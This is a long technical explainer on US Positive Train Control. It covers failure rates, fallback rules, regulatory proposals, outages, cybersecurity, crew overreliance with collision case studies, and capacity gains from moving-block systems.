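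Railroads do not count an initialization failure if the first attempt fails but a later one succeeds in the same place. A crew could therefore spend an hour restarting the onboard computer, and delay the trains behind, without adding to the total number of failures.

For each failure, railroads must tell the Federal Railroad Administration whether the cause was on the locomotive, beside the track, in the communications, in the back office or outside PTC. The statute, as quoted in Railway Age, also requires them to report the number of times they were due to start the system. The agency can therefore work out how often PTC fails per trip, but it does not seem to publish the rates.

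Until 2025, railroads had to file this form twice a year under a regulation and every quarter under a 2021 law. The Federal Railroad Administration repealed the twice-yearly requirement effective July 31, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Railroads Stop Filing the Same Train-Control Report Twice* (2025). The quarterly filings still provide the same information. The agency explained in the Federal Register that it had already decided to keep the quarterly schedule because it could spot a worsening stretch of track sooner and send inspectors there.

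### How many trips fail

In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's October 2024 proposal to change its PTC rules. These are the latest public figures.

Railway Age made a rough estimate of the passenger rate. Amtrak and two New York commuter railroads, the Long Island Rail Road and Metro-North, run about 2,000 trains a day between them, or 730,000 a year:

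236 / 730,000 ≈ 1 in 3,100 trains

Including the other commuter railroads' trains would lower the rate further. No similar estimate exists for freight, but 894 failures a year is only two or three a day across the country.

Both counts have a large gap, however. They leave out every failure that began on the locomotive, because the agency was interested in problems that stop many trains at once. Locomotive equipment is probably where most failures begin. Vieira and colleagues studied help-desk records from four railroads and estimated what would happen if particular kinds of failure became 2.5 times rarer, which would remove 60 percent of them. With 60 percent fewer onboard hardware failures, the time that trains ran without PTC protection would fall by 45 percent. That implies that onboard hardware caused about three-quarters of the unprotected time:

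0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If initialization failures followed the same pattern, the full passenger rate would be about four times higher, or roughly 1 in 800 trains. This estimate is very rough because it applies a pattern from one measure to another and uses data from 2018 to 2021, when railroads were still finishing installation. Even so, PTC would start on well over 99 percent of passenger trips.

By the same calculation, if human errors were 2.5 times rarer, PTC would cause a little over 18 percent less delay, so these errors accounted for about 30 percent of the delay. They include mistakes in starting the system and in using it during the trip, and were the largest cause of disruption at most of the railroads, ahead of faults in the onboard systems. Better training or a simpler start-up procedure might therefore improve punctuality more than better locomotive equipment would, though the equipment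 would do more for safety.

It is hard to say how reliability has changed since. Vieira and colleagues found that onboard software failures became steadily less frequent during 2020, and that hardware failures and human errors declined more slowly. But the records were poor. Railroads classified events differently, staff often described them in free text, and many events had no known cause. The team tried but failed to get the railroads to agree on a standard set of data. The Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020) describes a similar problem at Amtrak, which had to manually compile its data on whether PTC was running and so had incomplete reliability reports.

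An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly failures occur. Railroads voluntarily reported to the Federal Railroad Administration eight outages in 2023 that each stopped PTC from starting on several trains. If those eight caused all 1,130 of the failures in the agency's count, each affected an average of about 140 trains. The true average is probably lower, but a passenger is still much more likely to experience a failure during a railroad-wide outage than as an isolated fault.

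### Continuing without PTC

A train that loses PTC during a trip can continue under federal fallback rules at a reduced speed, which depends on the signals that remain. The limits in this table come from *PTC system use and failures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Signals on the line | Train | Highest speed without PTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Freight with cargo toxic to inhale | 30 mph |
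| None | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Freight with cargo toxic to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

The crew must report the failure to a designated official of the host railroad as soon as it is safe and practical. If the fault is in the locomotive's equipment, the train may continue only to the next place ahead that the railroad has designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. The rule sets no maximum distance, so a train could travel a long way if those places are far apart.

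The rules are stricter where PTC is the only means of sending the crew its orders. There, the train must keep to restricted speed until the dispatcher has set up an absolute block ahead of it, a section that no other train may occupy. Railroads can also propose their own fallback procedures, which the Federal Railroad Administration may approve if they are at least as safe.

The lower speeds make an accident less severe and give the crew more time to react, but they do not replace PTC. The Metrolink train at Chatsworth was moving at 42 mph when it passed the red signal, well below today's 59 mph fallback limit. Where PTC was the only equipment supervising speed, nothing enforces the fallback limit.

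### Failing at the platform

These rules apply only after a train has left its first terminal. If PTC fails a mile into the trip, the train can continue at up to 59 mph, but if it fails before departure, the train generally cannot leave.

From 2014, a temporary rule covered this case by letting a train depart under the fallback limits whatever the reason for the failure. The Federal Railroad Administration allowed this because it expected early problems that railroads would gradually fix. The rule expired at the end of 2022, along with a provision that let railroads turn PTC off for repairs after only notifying the agency. Railroads now need the agency's approval, and a decision can take up to 45 days.

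The October 2024 proposal would restore part of the old flexibility. If a failure stopped PTC from starting on several trains, they could run under the fallback limits for 24 hours. After that, they would have to keep to restricted speed until the railroad fixed the problem. A 30-mile commuter trip without stops would take about 31 minutes at 59 mph and 90 minutes at 20 mph, so the railroad would have a strong reason to make repairs quickly. The 24-hour allowance would not apply to a single train with faulty onboard equipment.

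The proposal has two other parts. Railroads that wanted to turn PTC off for planned work would have to explain why the shutdown was necessary, show that they had chosen the time with the least risk, and justify its length. Passenger railroads could also move an empty train with broken PTC to a repair shop at up to 49 mph, with an absolute block ahead and no track workers on the route. They now have to send a working locomotive to fetch it. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the net benefit of all three changes at $81.8 million over ten years.

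The agency consulted railroads and unions before publishing the proposal, and railroads strongly supported it. Commuter lines were particularly worried about a midday failure, which could leave people who had taken the train to work with no train home. Two of them, in Maryland and northern Indiana, reported that their recent outages had lasted only about two hours, so the 24-hour limit would rarely have affected them.

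The unions accepted the aim but feared more flexibility would make the railroads less safe or slower to repair PTC. The engineers' and signal workers' unions thought a railroad might send broken equipment to a distant shop when a nearer one was available. In response, the agency limited these trips to the next designated repair location. The Indiana railroad argued that nobody would overuse the exception, because one slow train can delay many others.

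The railroads have the better case that a train allowed to run at 59 mph when a fault occurs after departure should not be barred from moving at all when the same fault occurs before it. The unions are reasonably concerned that a railroad that can run without PTC has less reason to fix it, but a rule that becomes much stricter after a day largely addresses that concern.

The proposal had not taken effect by July 8, 2026, when the eCFR still contained the expired rule. In the meantime, railroads have to ask for permission separately for each outage.

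### The Florida outage

On December 5, 2025, the PTC back office servers failed at two Florida railroads, the intercity passenger railroad Brightline and the freight carrier Florida East Coast Railway. Both use I-ETMS, so their locomotives depend on these servers for current orders. The failure also affected another railroad that runs trains on Florida East Coast's track, according to the Federal Register (2025).

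Both companies asked the Federal Railroad Administration that day to let them keep running without PTC. The agency approved both requests within hours, since it can decide faster than its usual 45 days in an emergency. The permission lasted until 11:59 p.m. on December 8 and came with speed limits and other restrictions, which the agency set out in a separate letter. Under the standard fallback rules, passenger trains could have run at up to 59 mph, or 79 mph where cab signals and automatic train control were in use.

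The system worked reasonably well here because trains kept running and the agency kept some control over how they ran. But the companies could not know in advance what the agency would allow or how quickly it would answer. The public had no say beforehand, because the comment period ran until December 19, 11 days after the permission ended. The window of more than three days was also longer than the 24 hours the 2024 proposal would give railroads before restricted speed applied.

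The notice does not give the cause of the failure. Two companies lost their servers on the same day, which suggests that they shared some equipment, software or outside service.

Railroads may have to turn PTC off to keep its servers reliable. PolicyRisk's *Amtrak Wants to Tweak Its Train Safety Tech* (2025) reports that in October 2025, Amtrak asked for permission to turn PTC off every quarter through December 2030 while it worked on its back office. In February 2026, Amtrak asked for another temporary outage to upgrade a server, the Federal Railroad Administration announced.

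### Safe but not running

Engineers distinguish between safety, which means that a system does not cause harm when something goes wrong, and availability, which means that it is working when people need it. PTC gets much of its safety by giving up availability. For example, it stops a train at a green signal when the trackside radio has stopped transmitting.

Stopping is usually safer, but it turns small faults into delays. Railroads once had a goal of no more than one false enforcement per million train-miles. Vieira and colleagues widened this measure to include other unnecessary stops, such as those caused by a silent trackside radio, but the railroads had not agreed on a new target when the study ended.

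Reliability is difficult partly because PTC needs so many things to work at the same time. Suppose it depends on five parts, such as the server, the radio link, the satellite signal, the trackside unit and the onboard computer, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five work together only 99.5 percent of the time:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

PTC would then be unavailable for nearly 44 hours a year, even though each part would be down for less than nine. In practice, some faults have no immediate effect, because a wheel sensor can replace GPS during a short outage and the computer can use stored orders for several minutes.

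The usual remedy is to install a spare server. A server that is down 0.1 percent of the time is out for about nine hours a year. If a second one is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. But the two may run the same software, use the same network and receive the same faulty update, so a single fault could disable both at once and bring the expected downtime back to hours a year.

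Failures in shared equipment affect more trains. A broken onboard computer stops one train, but a failed trackside radio delays every train that passes it, and a failed server can affect the host railroad and all of its tenants. I-ETMS and ITCS both rely on GPS, which no railroad controls. Under the 2024 proposal, a train that could not start PTC because it had lost GPS or communications would have to try again at the next available location.

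PTC may fail because of a problem in another system. The Federal Railroad Administration knows of cases in which PTC would not start because a connected dispatching or data-storage system had failed.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker could target the same shared parts. As Athar and colleagues point out, fail-safe design assumes that faults are random and mostly independent, but an attacker can cause several at once or make a false message look genuine. Blocking a radio signal would normally make trains stop, which is disruptive but fairly safe. A false message that the system accepted would be more dangerous, because the computer could then work as designed but act on wrong information.

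So far, disruption seems the more realistic threat. In Poland in 2023, attackers halted trains by broadcasting a radio command, without breaking into the railroad's computers. The old radio system couldn't check who had sent the command. US rules require cryptographic protection for PTC's wireless messages so that the receiver can confirm who sent them and that nobody has altered them. This makes false commands much harder to send, but it can't keep a blocked radio link working.

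The Transportation Security Administration regulates railroad cybersecurity through directives. Those issued in 2021 and 2022 required the railroads they covered to report incidents to the federal government within 24 hours, control access to critical systems, monitor them for intrusions, and separate them from office networks so that trains could keep running if an office computer was compromised. Athar and colleagues, citing the agency's material from 2026, see the directives as a sign that cybersecurity has become part of keeping trains moving. They also warn that railroads often depend on a few suppliers, so one compromised update or password could affect systems that appear to be separate.

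### Reliable enough for what?

PTC does not have to be extremely reliable to be a good backup. In 2007 and 2008, violations at four large railroads led to about six accidents a year. If PTC were off 1 percent of the time and worked perfectly otherwise, the expected number would be:

6 × 0.01 = 0.06 a year

That is about one accident every 17 years instead of six every year. This rate is 25 times the 0.0024 accidents a year that Brosseau and colleagues calculated for trains that PTC fails to stop in time. Railroads would therefore improve safety more by keeping PTC switched on than by making its braking calculation more cautious, at least while PTC is off more than about 0.04 percent of the time.

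A driverless train would need a far more reliable control system, because nobody on board could take over when it failed. Suppose a railroad ran 1,000 driverless trains a day and one in 3,000 lost its control system en route. On average, a train would be stranded on the main line every three days, blocking the traffic behind it until someone reached it or restored the system remotely. Vieira and colleagues modelled replacing a faulty lead locomotive in 60 minutes, or even 30, as an improvement for railroads that already had crews on their trains.

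A machine that drove with no independent check would also have to meet a stricter safety requirement. Engineers at the four railroads exceeded their authority about once per million miles. With PTC off 1 percent of the time, a train would exceed its authority without protection only about once per 100 million miles. To match that rate, the machine would have to make such errors 100 times less often than those engineers.

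An automated train could have separate equipment to check its driving software, as automated metros do. But the two systems would have to be independent in practice. If both used the same track map, position and server, one wrong speed limit could cause both to make the same error. Even then, an engineer could see the signal and may have heard the speed limit from the dispatcher by radio.

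## Do crews rely on it too much?

An engineer can make up for a PTC failure only by staying alert while PTC is working. A reliable safety system may make this harder, because someone who expects a machine to catch mistakes may look less carefully for them. At the FRA's request, Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999) considered in *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation* whether crews might rely on PTC too much and whether it might distract them from other work.

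There is now some evidence of both, but most of it is weak. Concern about reliance centers on restricted speed operation, where PTC enforces a maximum speed but the crew is responsible for avoiding collisions.

### Seven collisions

In its September 2026 advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration listed seven recent collisions in which crews appear to have broken the restricted speed rule or disobeyed a related signal. The agency's findings on these collisions are preliminary.

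| Date | Speed at collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2024 | 12 mph | Freight train hit a helper train; no derailment |
| March 2, 2024 | 13 mph | Three cars derailed, and a third train hit them |
| December 6, 2024 | 20 mph | 18 cars of the two trains derailed |
| December 23, 2024 | 30 mph | Four locomotives and four cars derailed |
| December 19, 2025 | 17 mph | Passenger equipment derailed, injuring passengers and crew |
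| January 30, 2026 | 27 mph | Moving train hit a standing one |
| May 18, 2026 | 13 mph | Six freight cars derailed |

The agency's investigations and field observations suggest that some crews treat the speed PTC enforces in Restricted Mode as the whole rule. A crew that assumes it is complying because it is below 20 mph may not slow down enough for a curve, fog or a heavy train. NASA C3RS's *Restricted Speed* (2025), a newsletter from a program that collects confidential reports of close calls from railroad workers, similarly says that many people read the definition of restricted speed and simply run at 20 mph.

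The speeds in the table only partly fit this explanation. A crew using the enforced limit as a target would run close to 20 mph, as two of the trains did. Three others were going 12 or 13 mph, although they may have braked before the impact. The other two were going 27 and 30 mph, so PTC was evidently not holding them to 20. The advisory does not identify which trains were in Restricted Mode. It also lists distraction, poor train handling and failure to slow down in poor visibility as causes.

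Supervisors regularly check whether crews follow the rules, but the agency also found that railroads did too little testing on lines with PTC of whether crews could stop within half the distance they could see. It wants more tests of trains following others into occupied blocks, with supervisors reviewing speed recordings and onboard video where practical. A speed recording alone can show that a train stayed below 20 mph, but not whether it was going slowly enough to stop in time.

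### What PTC does not detect

I-ETMS enforces the restricted speed limit in two situations. When a signal lets a train follow another into an occupied block, PTC applies the limit automatically and still enforces stop signals farther along. When a crew has to pick up or drop off cars, the engineer can select Restricted Mode. The locomotive then enforces the limit by itself, and PTC no longer stops the train at a red signal.

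PTC does not detect standing equipment in either situation, and it does not measure how far the engineer can see. The FRA warns that PTC also does not detect misaligned switches in Restricted Mode. Crews also have to allow for wet leaves, frost or ice on the rails, even when PTC permits a higher speed.

In the advisory's example of a crew that can see 20 car lengths ahead, the train must be able to stop within about 600 feet (183 meters). With the braking figures used earlier, a 10-second delay followed by braking at 0.20 m/s², a train at 20 mph (8.94 meters per second) needs:

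8.94 × 10 + 8.94²/(2 × 0.20) ≈ 89 + 200 = 289 meters

That is about 950 feet, more than one and a half times what the rule allows, and PTC would not apply the brakes. The next table shows the highest speed that meets the rule, based on the same figures and assuming 60-foot cars and level track.

| Clear track in view | Distance in which the train must stop | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 car lengths | 960 feet | 20 mph |
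| 20 car lengths | 600 feet | 15 mph |
| 10 car lengths | 300 feet | 10 mph |
| 5 car lengths | 150 feet | 6 mph |

Breaking the rule does not always lead to a collision. If a standing train came into view 20 car lengths ahead and the engineer braked at once, a train going 20 mph would stop about 77 meters short of it. If the engineer took nine seconds to notice, the train would hit it. Two trains approaching each other at 20 mph would collide if they came into view at that distance, even if both engineers braked immediately. Where the view is shorter than about 16 car lengths, a train at the enforced limit cannot stop in time for a standing train.

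In the March 2024 collision near Easton, Pennsylvania, the engineer knew that another train was in the block but assumed it was still moving, according to the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025). The train had stopped, and a curve, high ground and vegetation hid it until the engineer was about eight car lengths away. The collision pushed derailed cars onto the next track, where a westbound train struck them just over a minute later. Two of the westbound train's locomotives ended up partly in the Lehigh River. Four crew members had minor injuries.

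With 60-foot cars, the engineer should have been able to stop within 240 feet. Based on the same braking figures, the train could have stopped in that distance only at about 8 mph or less, and it was going 13 mph. The engineer mostly used the locomotives' own brakes, which barely slowed the train in the last 17 seconds.

This does not look like overreliance on PTC. The engineer was well below the enforced limit and was wrong about the train ahead, a mistake crews could make long before PTC existed. PTC could not correct the mistake because it did not have the other train's position.

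### The collision near Carey, Ohio

A train in Restricted Mode can also run past a red signal, as a CSX freight train did near Carey, Ohio, on August 12, 2019. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2019-1358* (2020) gives the fullest account.

The train stopped at about 4 a.m. to leave its last 30 cars in a siding. PTC had been working normally until then. According to *Trains* magazine, CSX's instructions called for Restricted Mode during this kind of work. The engineer selected it so that the train could back into the siding. When the crew finished, the conductor was near the rear of the train, which was still 9,497 feet long. The crew agreed that a taxi would take the conductor to a road crossing near a junction called CP Springs, and the engineer would drive the train there alone.

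Before returning PTC to normal operation, the engineer had to update its description of the train, which was now 30 cars shorter. The conductor was bringing that information in the taxi, so the engineer set off in Restricted Mode, in which PTC would warn at 19 mph and brake at 21 mph.

The train reached 13 mph, slowed almost to a stop, reached 10 mph and slowed almost to a stop again. At about 5:07 a.m., the engineer sped up once more and passed the red signal at CP Springs at about 9 mph. A train loaded with sand was crossing from one track to another just ahead. The engineer sounded the horn but never braked, and the locomotive hit the sand train's sixth car. More than 20 cars derailed, and the engineers of both trains had minor injuries.

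The engineer who passed the signal was drunk. A sample taken more than six hours later showed a blood alcohol concentration of 0.115 percent. The FRA estimated that it was 0.17 to 0.23 percent at the time of the collision, about four to six times the federal limit, which AP reported as 0.04 percent.

The FRA and the NTSB agree on the main cause but not on the role of PTC. The FRA classified the accident as one that PTC could not have prevented, because the system worked as designed in Restricted Mode, but it also concluded that PTC in its normal active state would have stopped the train before the signal. The NTSB's *Collision of Two CSX Transportation Freight Trains* names the system's design as a contributing cause, because the design let the train keep running on the main track in Restricted Mode.

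The NTSB has the better argument. PTC exists to protect against an engineer failing to respond to a signal, so its protection should not depend on that engineer turning it back on.

CSX had a rule about this, but it was unclear. CSX told crews in a bulletin to reactivate PTC "prior to departing location," and the FRA decided that this did not require the engineer to reactivate it before leaving the place where the crew had dropped off the cars. It seems to have been unclear whether pulling forward to collect the conductor counted as departing. CSX later reworded the rule to require crews to turn off Restricted Mode before the first movement away.

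The new wording is better, but an engineer that drunk is unlikely to follow it. In its 2023 report on PTC, the NTSB criticized "overreliance on administrative controls" to prevent unsafe use of this mode on main tracks, according to Mass Transit's *NTSB calls on FRA to formulate plan to incorporate new technology*. In other words, the railroads were relying on rules to prevent misuse that the equipment could prevent.

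### Engineers in a simulator

After an accident, investigators can rarely establish what the engineer had expected PTC to do. Researchers can study this better in a simulator, where they can watch how people drive with the automation on and off.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) summarizes one such project, which the contractor Alion Science and Technology carried out in 2015 and 2016. Three professional engineers drove a simulated 17-mile line in ten sessions of about half an hour each. They drove some sessions manually and others with PTC or with Trip Optimizer, an energy management system. The busiest sessions added a work zone, a temporary speed limit and a road crossing where the train had to stop.

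The researchers saw three kinds of error, which Sebok (2017), in *Investigating Human-Automation Interaction and Human Error in the Locomotive Cab*, describes in more detail:

- **A missed request.** Trip Optimizer displayed a message asking which track the train would take. The engineer was busy communicating, missed the message, and then did not notice that the software had stopped driving.
- **A late stop.** An engineer overshot the road crossing by 370 feet after misjudging a long downhill slope, although the display showed the slope and the conductor had given a reminder.
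- **Speeding.** An engineer averaged 58 mph, and reached 63, over 1.2 miles of track with a 45 mph limit. The engineer had misunderstood the limit, and nothing on the displays drew enough attention to the mistake.

PTC was not in use during any of these errors, so they don't show crews relying on it too much. The researchers concluded that PTC would have prevented the speeding. The missed request shows how automation can mislead an engineer about who is in control, but that software was driving the train, which PTC does not do.

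The team also used computer models to predict where engineers might make mistakes. One model estimated an engineer's workload and the chance of error in each task. It put the chance of error at about 1 in 100 for confirming whether the automation was on and for judging speed. Another model predicted which display changes an engineer would notice. The researchers found that the missed request and the speeding were consistent with these predictions.

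This agreement is not strong evidence for the models. They predicted only that the errors were plausible, and ten sessions are far too few to check a rate of 1 in 100. The sessions were also not a controlled comparison, and the team could not find an engineer with long experience with both systems.

A study by General Electric (2017), which made Trip Optimizer, found that appropriate automation could improve engineers' vigilance. But it also found that engineers exceeded the system's design limits in 3 to 6 percent of changes between modes. The company had a commercial interest in favorable results, so the unfavorable one is a little more persuasive.

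### What crews report

For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (2021), Hooey, Marfise and colleagues interviewed 40 railroad workers who had reported close calls to the NASA program. Thirty-seven said they did not tend to rely on PTC for handling their trains. One said, "I don't trust the PTC system, so I operate like it wasn't there."

Distraction was a much more common complaint. Thirty of the 40 said PTC had distracted them in the previous three months, 19 of them because of its audible alerts. Some disliked that a loud sound signaled when they could speed up. Twenty-six said PTC had increased their workload, and nobody said it had reduced it. Even so, 35 found the warnings effective for directing their attention and indicating what to do.

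Twenty-six people also said PTC had changed how they handled their trains, and 23 of them described driving more cautiously, for example by braking earlier. This may be partly a response to the system's early braking.

These answers probably understate reliance, because people do not always notice it in themselves. NASA's analysts had seen a recent rise in reports of engineers forgetting that a lower speed limit applied once PTC was off. Other engineers who broke temporary speed limits cited a PTC malfunction as a contributing factor, which suggests they had been using the system as a reminder. Relying on it this way is risky, because 30 of the 40 said PTC had failed to enforce a known restriction, or to show a crossing warning, at least once in three months.

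The sample is also likely to be unusually skeptical of PTC. Everyone interviewed had reported a close call in which PTC was the primary problem, and someone who has just had trouble with a system is less likely to trust it.

### The Automation Awareness Assistant

The FRA has also paid for research on a display, called the Automation Awareness Assistant, to help engineers notice when automation goes wrong. *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* (Cowen, Haaren and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase, which ended in February 2023.

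In that phase, the team designed the assistant but did not build it. They analyzed the engineer's tasks and described how the display would work during a normal trip by a very long train. The assistant's software would track the train's location, length, cars and schedule, along with other traffic. It would use this information to check whether the train was performing as expected, alert the engineer to a possible fault and suggest what to do. The team did not settle how many alerts an engineer needs or where the display should show them.

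The team later built prototype software and tested it in the FRA's cab simulator before the project ended in January 2024. Luczak reports in *FRA Issues Tech Reports, Research Results* that the agency called the test successful, but gives no measurements of whether engineers noticed faults sooner or made fewer errors. This account shows that the software can run in a simulated cab, not that it makes crews safer. Deciding how many alerts to give may be the hardest part of the design, since many of the people NASA interviewed already found PTC's sounds distracting.

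### Does PTC prevent more errors than it causes?

At normal speeds, PTC almost certainly prevents more accidents than reliance on it causes. Reliance is dangerous at those speeds mainly when the system is off or has the wrong information. If it made engineers ten times as likely to miss a signal, the earlier estimate of 0.06 accidents a year with PTC off 1 percent of the time would rise to 0.6, still a tenth of the number without PTC. Engineers would have to become about 100 times as likely to miss a signal to cancel the benefit, and there is no evidence in the interviews or simulator sessions of a change anywhere near that large.

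This argument does not work at restricted speed, because PTC lets the train continue toward whatever is ahead, so even a modest loss of attention could cause more collisions. They would usually be less severe, since a train at 20 mph has less than a sixth of the energy it has at 50 mph. The FRA's list of seven collisions mentions injuries but no deaths, whereas the Graniteville and Chatsworth collisions alone killed 34 people. Overreliance therefore probably causes much less harm than PTC prevents, but it is still worth addressing.

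It is also unclear whether PTC has made crews worse at following the restricted speed rule. Crews were already breaking the rule in 2012, when the FRA issued an earlier advisory on the subject and very few locomotives had PTC to enforce a limit. PTC may have encouraged some crews to run at 20 mph while stopping others from running at 30, and the collision reports cannot show which effect is larger.

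Railroads could use the speed recorders on their locomotives to check whether crews treat the enforced limit as a target. If crews do, their speeds should bunch just below it, even on curves where they cannot see far. Recordings from the same curve before and after PTC would show whether the bunching is new. To tell whether collisions have become more common, the agency would also need to know how many miles trains run at restricted speed. Liu and colleagues describe the safety of restricted-speed operations as a gap in the research.

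For normal speeds, the most useful figure would be how often engineers pass red signals when PTC is off. If engineers who are used to PTC exceed their authority without it much more often than the old rate of about once per million miles, they have come to depend on it. These events may be too rare to give a quick answer, so a controlled simulator experiment would also help. *Experimental Investigation of Automation-induced Human Error in the Locomotive Cab*, a federal research filing, describes a plan to recruit engineers and conductors with experience of both PTC and Trip Optimizer. To test for reliance on PTC, such an experiment would need to include runs in which PTC fails without warning and compare engineers who are used to it with engineers who are not.

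## Could the installed equipment let trains run closer together?

The equipment railroads installed for PTC could let trains run closer together, but only if railroads change how they use it. As an overlay, PTC keeps the old spacing and adds cautious braking, so it slightly reduces how many trains a busy line can carry. Researchers working for the FRA have designed three successors that would recover this capacity and add more. The simplest would need little more than new data and rules, while the most advanced would need a dependable way to locate the rear of every train and a new way to find broken rails.

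### Why the overlay costs capacity

PTC enforces the signals, so the signal blocks still determine how closely trains can run. On a line with four signal aspects, a train approaching an occupied block meets a green signal, then flashing yellow, yellow and red, each one block after the last. According to Vieira and colleagues, railroads make these blocks long enough for the worst-braking train on the line to stop from full speed within two blocks. Trains with better brakes have to keep the same distance.

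The yellow signals also slow trains that have plenty of room. An engineer who passes a flashing yellow may have to slow to 30 mph, even if the track ahead clears a minute later.

PTC then makes engineers brake earlier. Vieira and colleagues estimated that a freight train slows by 0.5 mph per second when the engineer brakes normally, but by only 0.29 mph per second when the engineer has to stay ahead of PTC's warnings. From 60 mph, the stopping distances are:

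60² / (2 × 0.5 × 3,600) = 1.0 mile

60² / (2 × 0.29 × 3,600) ≈ 1.7 miles

Starting to slow 0.7 miles sooner delays the train by about 40 seconds per stop. On a busy line, it can also delay the trains behind.

### How the gap could shrink

Suppose train B is following train A at 60 mph on a line with 1.5-mile blocks. Train B needs 2 miles to stop, including a margin for warning time, position errors and radio delays. The sketch shows the smallest gap that lets train B stay at 60 mph. Each character between the trains represents a quarter of a mile. Equals signs show braking distance and margin, and dashes show the extra space that the blocks add.

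```
Ordinary signals          B>========----------A>   4.5 miles
Enhanced Overlay PTC      B>========------A>       3.5 miles
The same, half blocks     B>========---A>          2.75 miles
Full Moving Block         B>========A>             2 miles
```

With ordinary signals, train B, following train A, needs three clear blocks ahead to find every signal green. Under Enhanced Overlay PTC, train B needs only enough room to stop at the red signal. But that signal stays red until train A's last car leaves the block, so the gap still includes a whole block. Under Full Moving Block, train B needs only enough room to stop before reaching train A's last car.

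Train length adds to the spacing. If each train is 1.5 miles long, the front ends of successive trains are 6 miles apart with ordinary signals and 3.5 miles apart with Full Moving Block. At 60 mph, that allows 10 trains an hour with ordinary signals and 17 with Full Moving Block.

### Enhanced Overlay PTC

Enhanced Overlay PTC uses all the existing equipment and removes the speed limits that come with yellow and flashing yellow signals. A railroad would edit the locomotive's track database so that the codes for these two signals mean "clear." The computer would still enforce the red signal beyond them, using its ordinary braking calculation.

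The Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of Enhanced Overlay Positive Train Control (EO-PTC)* (2020) specifies that a train would still have to obey the yellow signals whenever its PTC is not active. Railroads would need to change their operating rules, train their crews and perhaps put up signs where the new rules begin. They could introduce the change one signal at a time.

The benefit is greatest on single track, where trains in opposite directions pass at sidings. Today, a train approaching a siding has to slow for a yellow signal if the other train is still pulling in. With Enhanced Overlay, the approaching train could hold its speed until it came within braking distance of the red signal. It would not have to slow at all if the other train cleared the main track before then.

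This step adds no new safety protection, and it makes trains depend more on PTC, which would no longer be purely a backup. An engineer who obeys a yellow signal today is already slowing before the red one. Under Enhanced Overlay, the train might pass the yellow at 60 mph, and the engineer would rely on the display to know when to brake. An error in the train's recorded weight or length would then matter more. Vieira and colleagues strongly recommend the change for all signalled lines, but only where accurate train data reach PTC on time.

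### Quasi-Moving Block

In Quasi-Moving Block, an office computer gives each train an exclusive electronic authority for a stretch of track. As the train moves, its onboard computer releases the track behind it, and the office can assign that track to the next train. The locomotive still receives reports from switches and track circuits by radio.

Quasi-Moving Block would mainly improve safety. PTC could not prevent the collision near Easton because it did not have the position of the train ahead. With Quasi-Moving Block, a following train's authority would end behind the train ahead, and the computer could enforce that limit at any speed. The protection would be partial until the system could reliably locate the rear of the train ahead. Exclusive authorities would also help protect a train that a track circuit failed to detect, for example because of rust on the rails.

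Railroads could keep their radios and much of their onboard equipment, but they would need new office software to issue the authorities and check that none overlap. They would also have to change the onboard software, and every train on the main track would need an authority. Railroads could then remove trackside signals and move the logic that controls junctions into central computers.

Exclusive authorities alone add little capacity. Kindt, Khater and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Rail and Rollout Detection to Support QMB Operations*, explain that the fixed track circuits still limit how closely trains can follow each other at normal speed. Shortening the circuits is one remedy, and it would cost less under Quasi-Moving Block than with ordinary signals because the railroad would not have to add a signal for each new circuit.

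### Full Moving Block

Full Moving Block would use the same exclusive authorities but extend each one to the last reported position of the train ahead and update it almost continuously. A following train would no longer have to wait for a whole block to clear. Railroads could also use Full Moving Block in dark territory without first installing signals.

Full Moving Block would keep the safety benefits of Quasi-Moving Block, but it could not rely on ordinary track circuits to detect trains or broken rails. Trains without the new equipment could still use the line, but they would need more space around them.

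Vieira and colleagues simulated all three steps on signalled lines with one, two and three tracks. The table compares how much traffic each could handle when trains took an average of 130 minutes to travel 100 miles.

| Train control | What it adds | Capacity compared with no PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Today's overlay | | −1.9% |
| Enhanced Overlay PTC | Track data, rules and training | +4.2% |
| Quasi-Moving Block, with track circuits half as long | Exclusive authorities, office and onboard software, more track circuits | +7.3% |
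| Full Moving Block | Dependable rear-of-train location, new broken-rail detection | +10.4% |

A line that could handle 40 trains a day before PTC would handle about 39 with the overlay, 42 with Enhanced Overlay and 44 with Full Moving Block. Enhanced Overlay therefore provides about half of Full Moving Block's improvement over today's system, with almost none of the new equipment that Full Moving Block needs.

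These gains are much smaller than the spacing sketch implies. In a separate calculation that assumed identical trains running in one direction at constant speed, Vieira and colleagues found theoretical gains of over 50 percent for Enhanced Overlay and over 200 percent for Full Moving Block in the best cases. On real lines, trains wait at sidings and catch up with slower ones, so the minimum gap between trains often isn't what limits traffic.

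The simulated figures are a better guide for a typical line, although they have limits too. The software could only approximate moving blocks with fixed blocks a tenth of a mile long, and this comparison left out PTC failures. The study did not estimate costs.

Busier lines should gain more, since the differences between the systems widened as traffic increased. In a model of the Chicago area, the more advanced systems reduced delays significantly. They also helped trains recover after a track closed for repairs, because the queued trains could leave closer together.

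### Where does the train end?

For one train to follow another at braking distance, its locomotive needs the position of the last car of the train ahead. PTC now estimates that position from the location of the front locomotive and the recorded length of the train. *The Way Forward* (Vantuono, 2022) reports that the length typically comes from the railroad's computer records and that the engineer confirms or corrects it.

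That estimate is too unreliable to keep trains apart at speed. If the recorded length is too short, the system could treat track as clear while the last cars are still on it. The problem is worse if a train separates and leaves cars behind. Track circuits would still detect those cars, but a system that located the rear of the train by subtracting the recorded length from the locomotive's position would miss them.

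A device on the last car could solve both problems by reporting its own position. If cars broke away, the device would stay with them, and its distance from the front of the train would grow beyond the train's expected length. The system could then keep other trains away from the detached cars.

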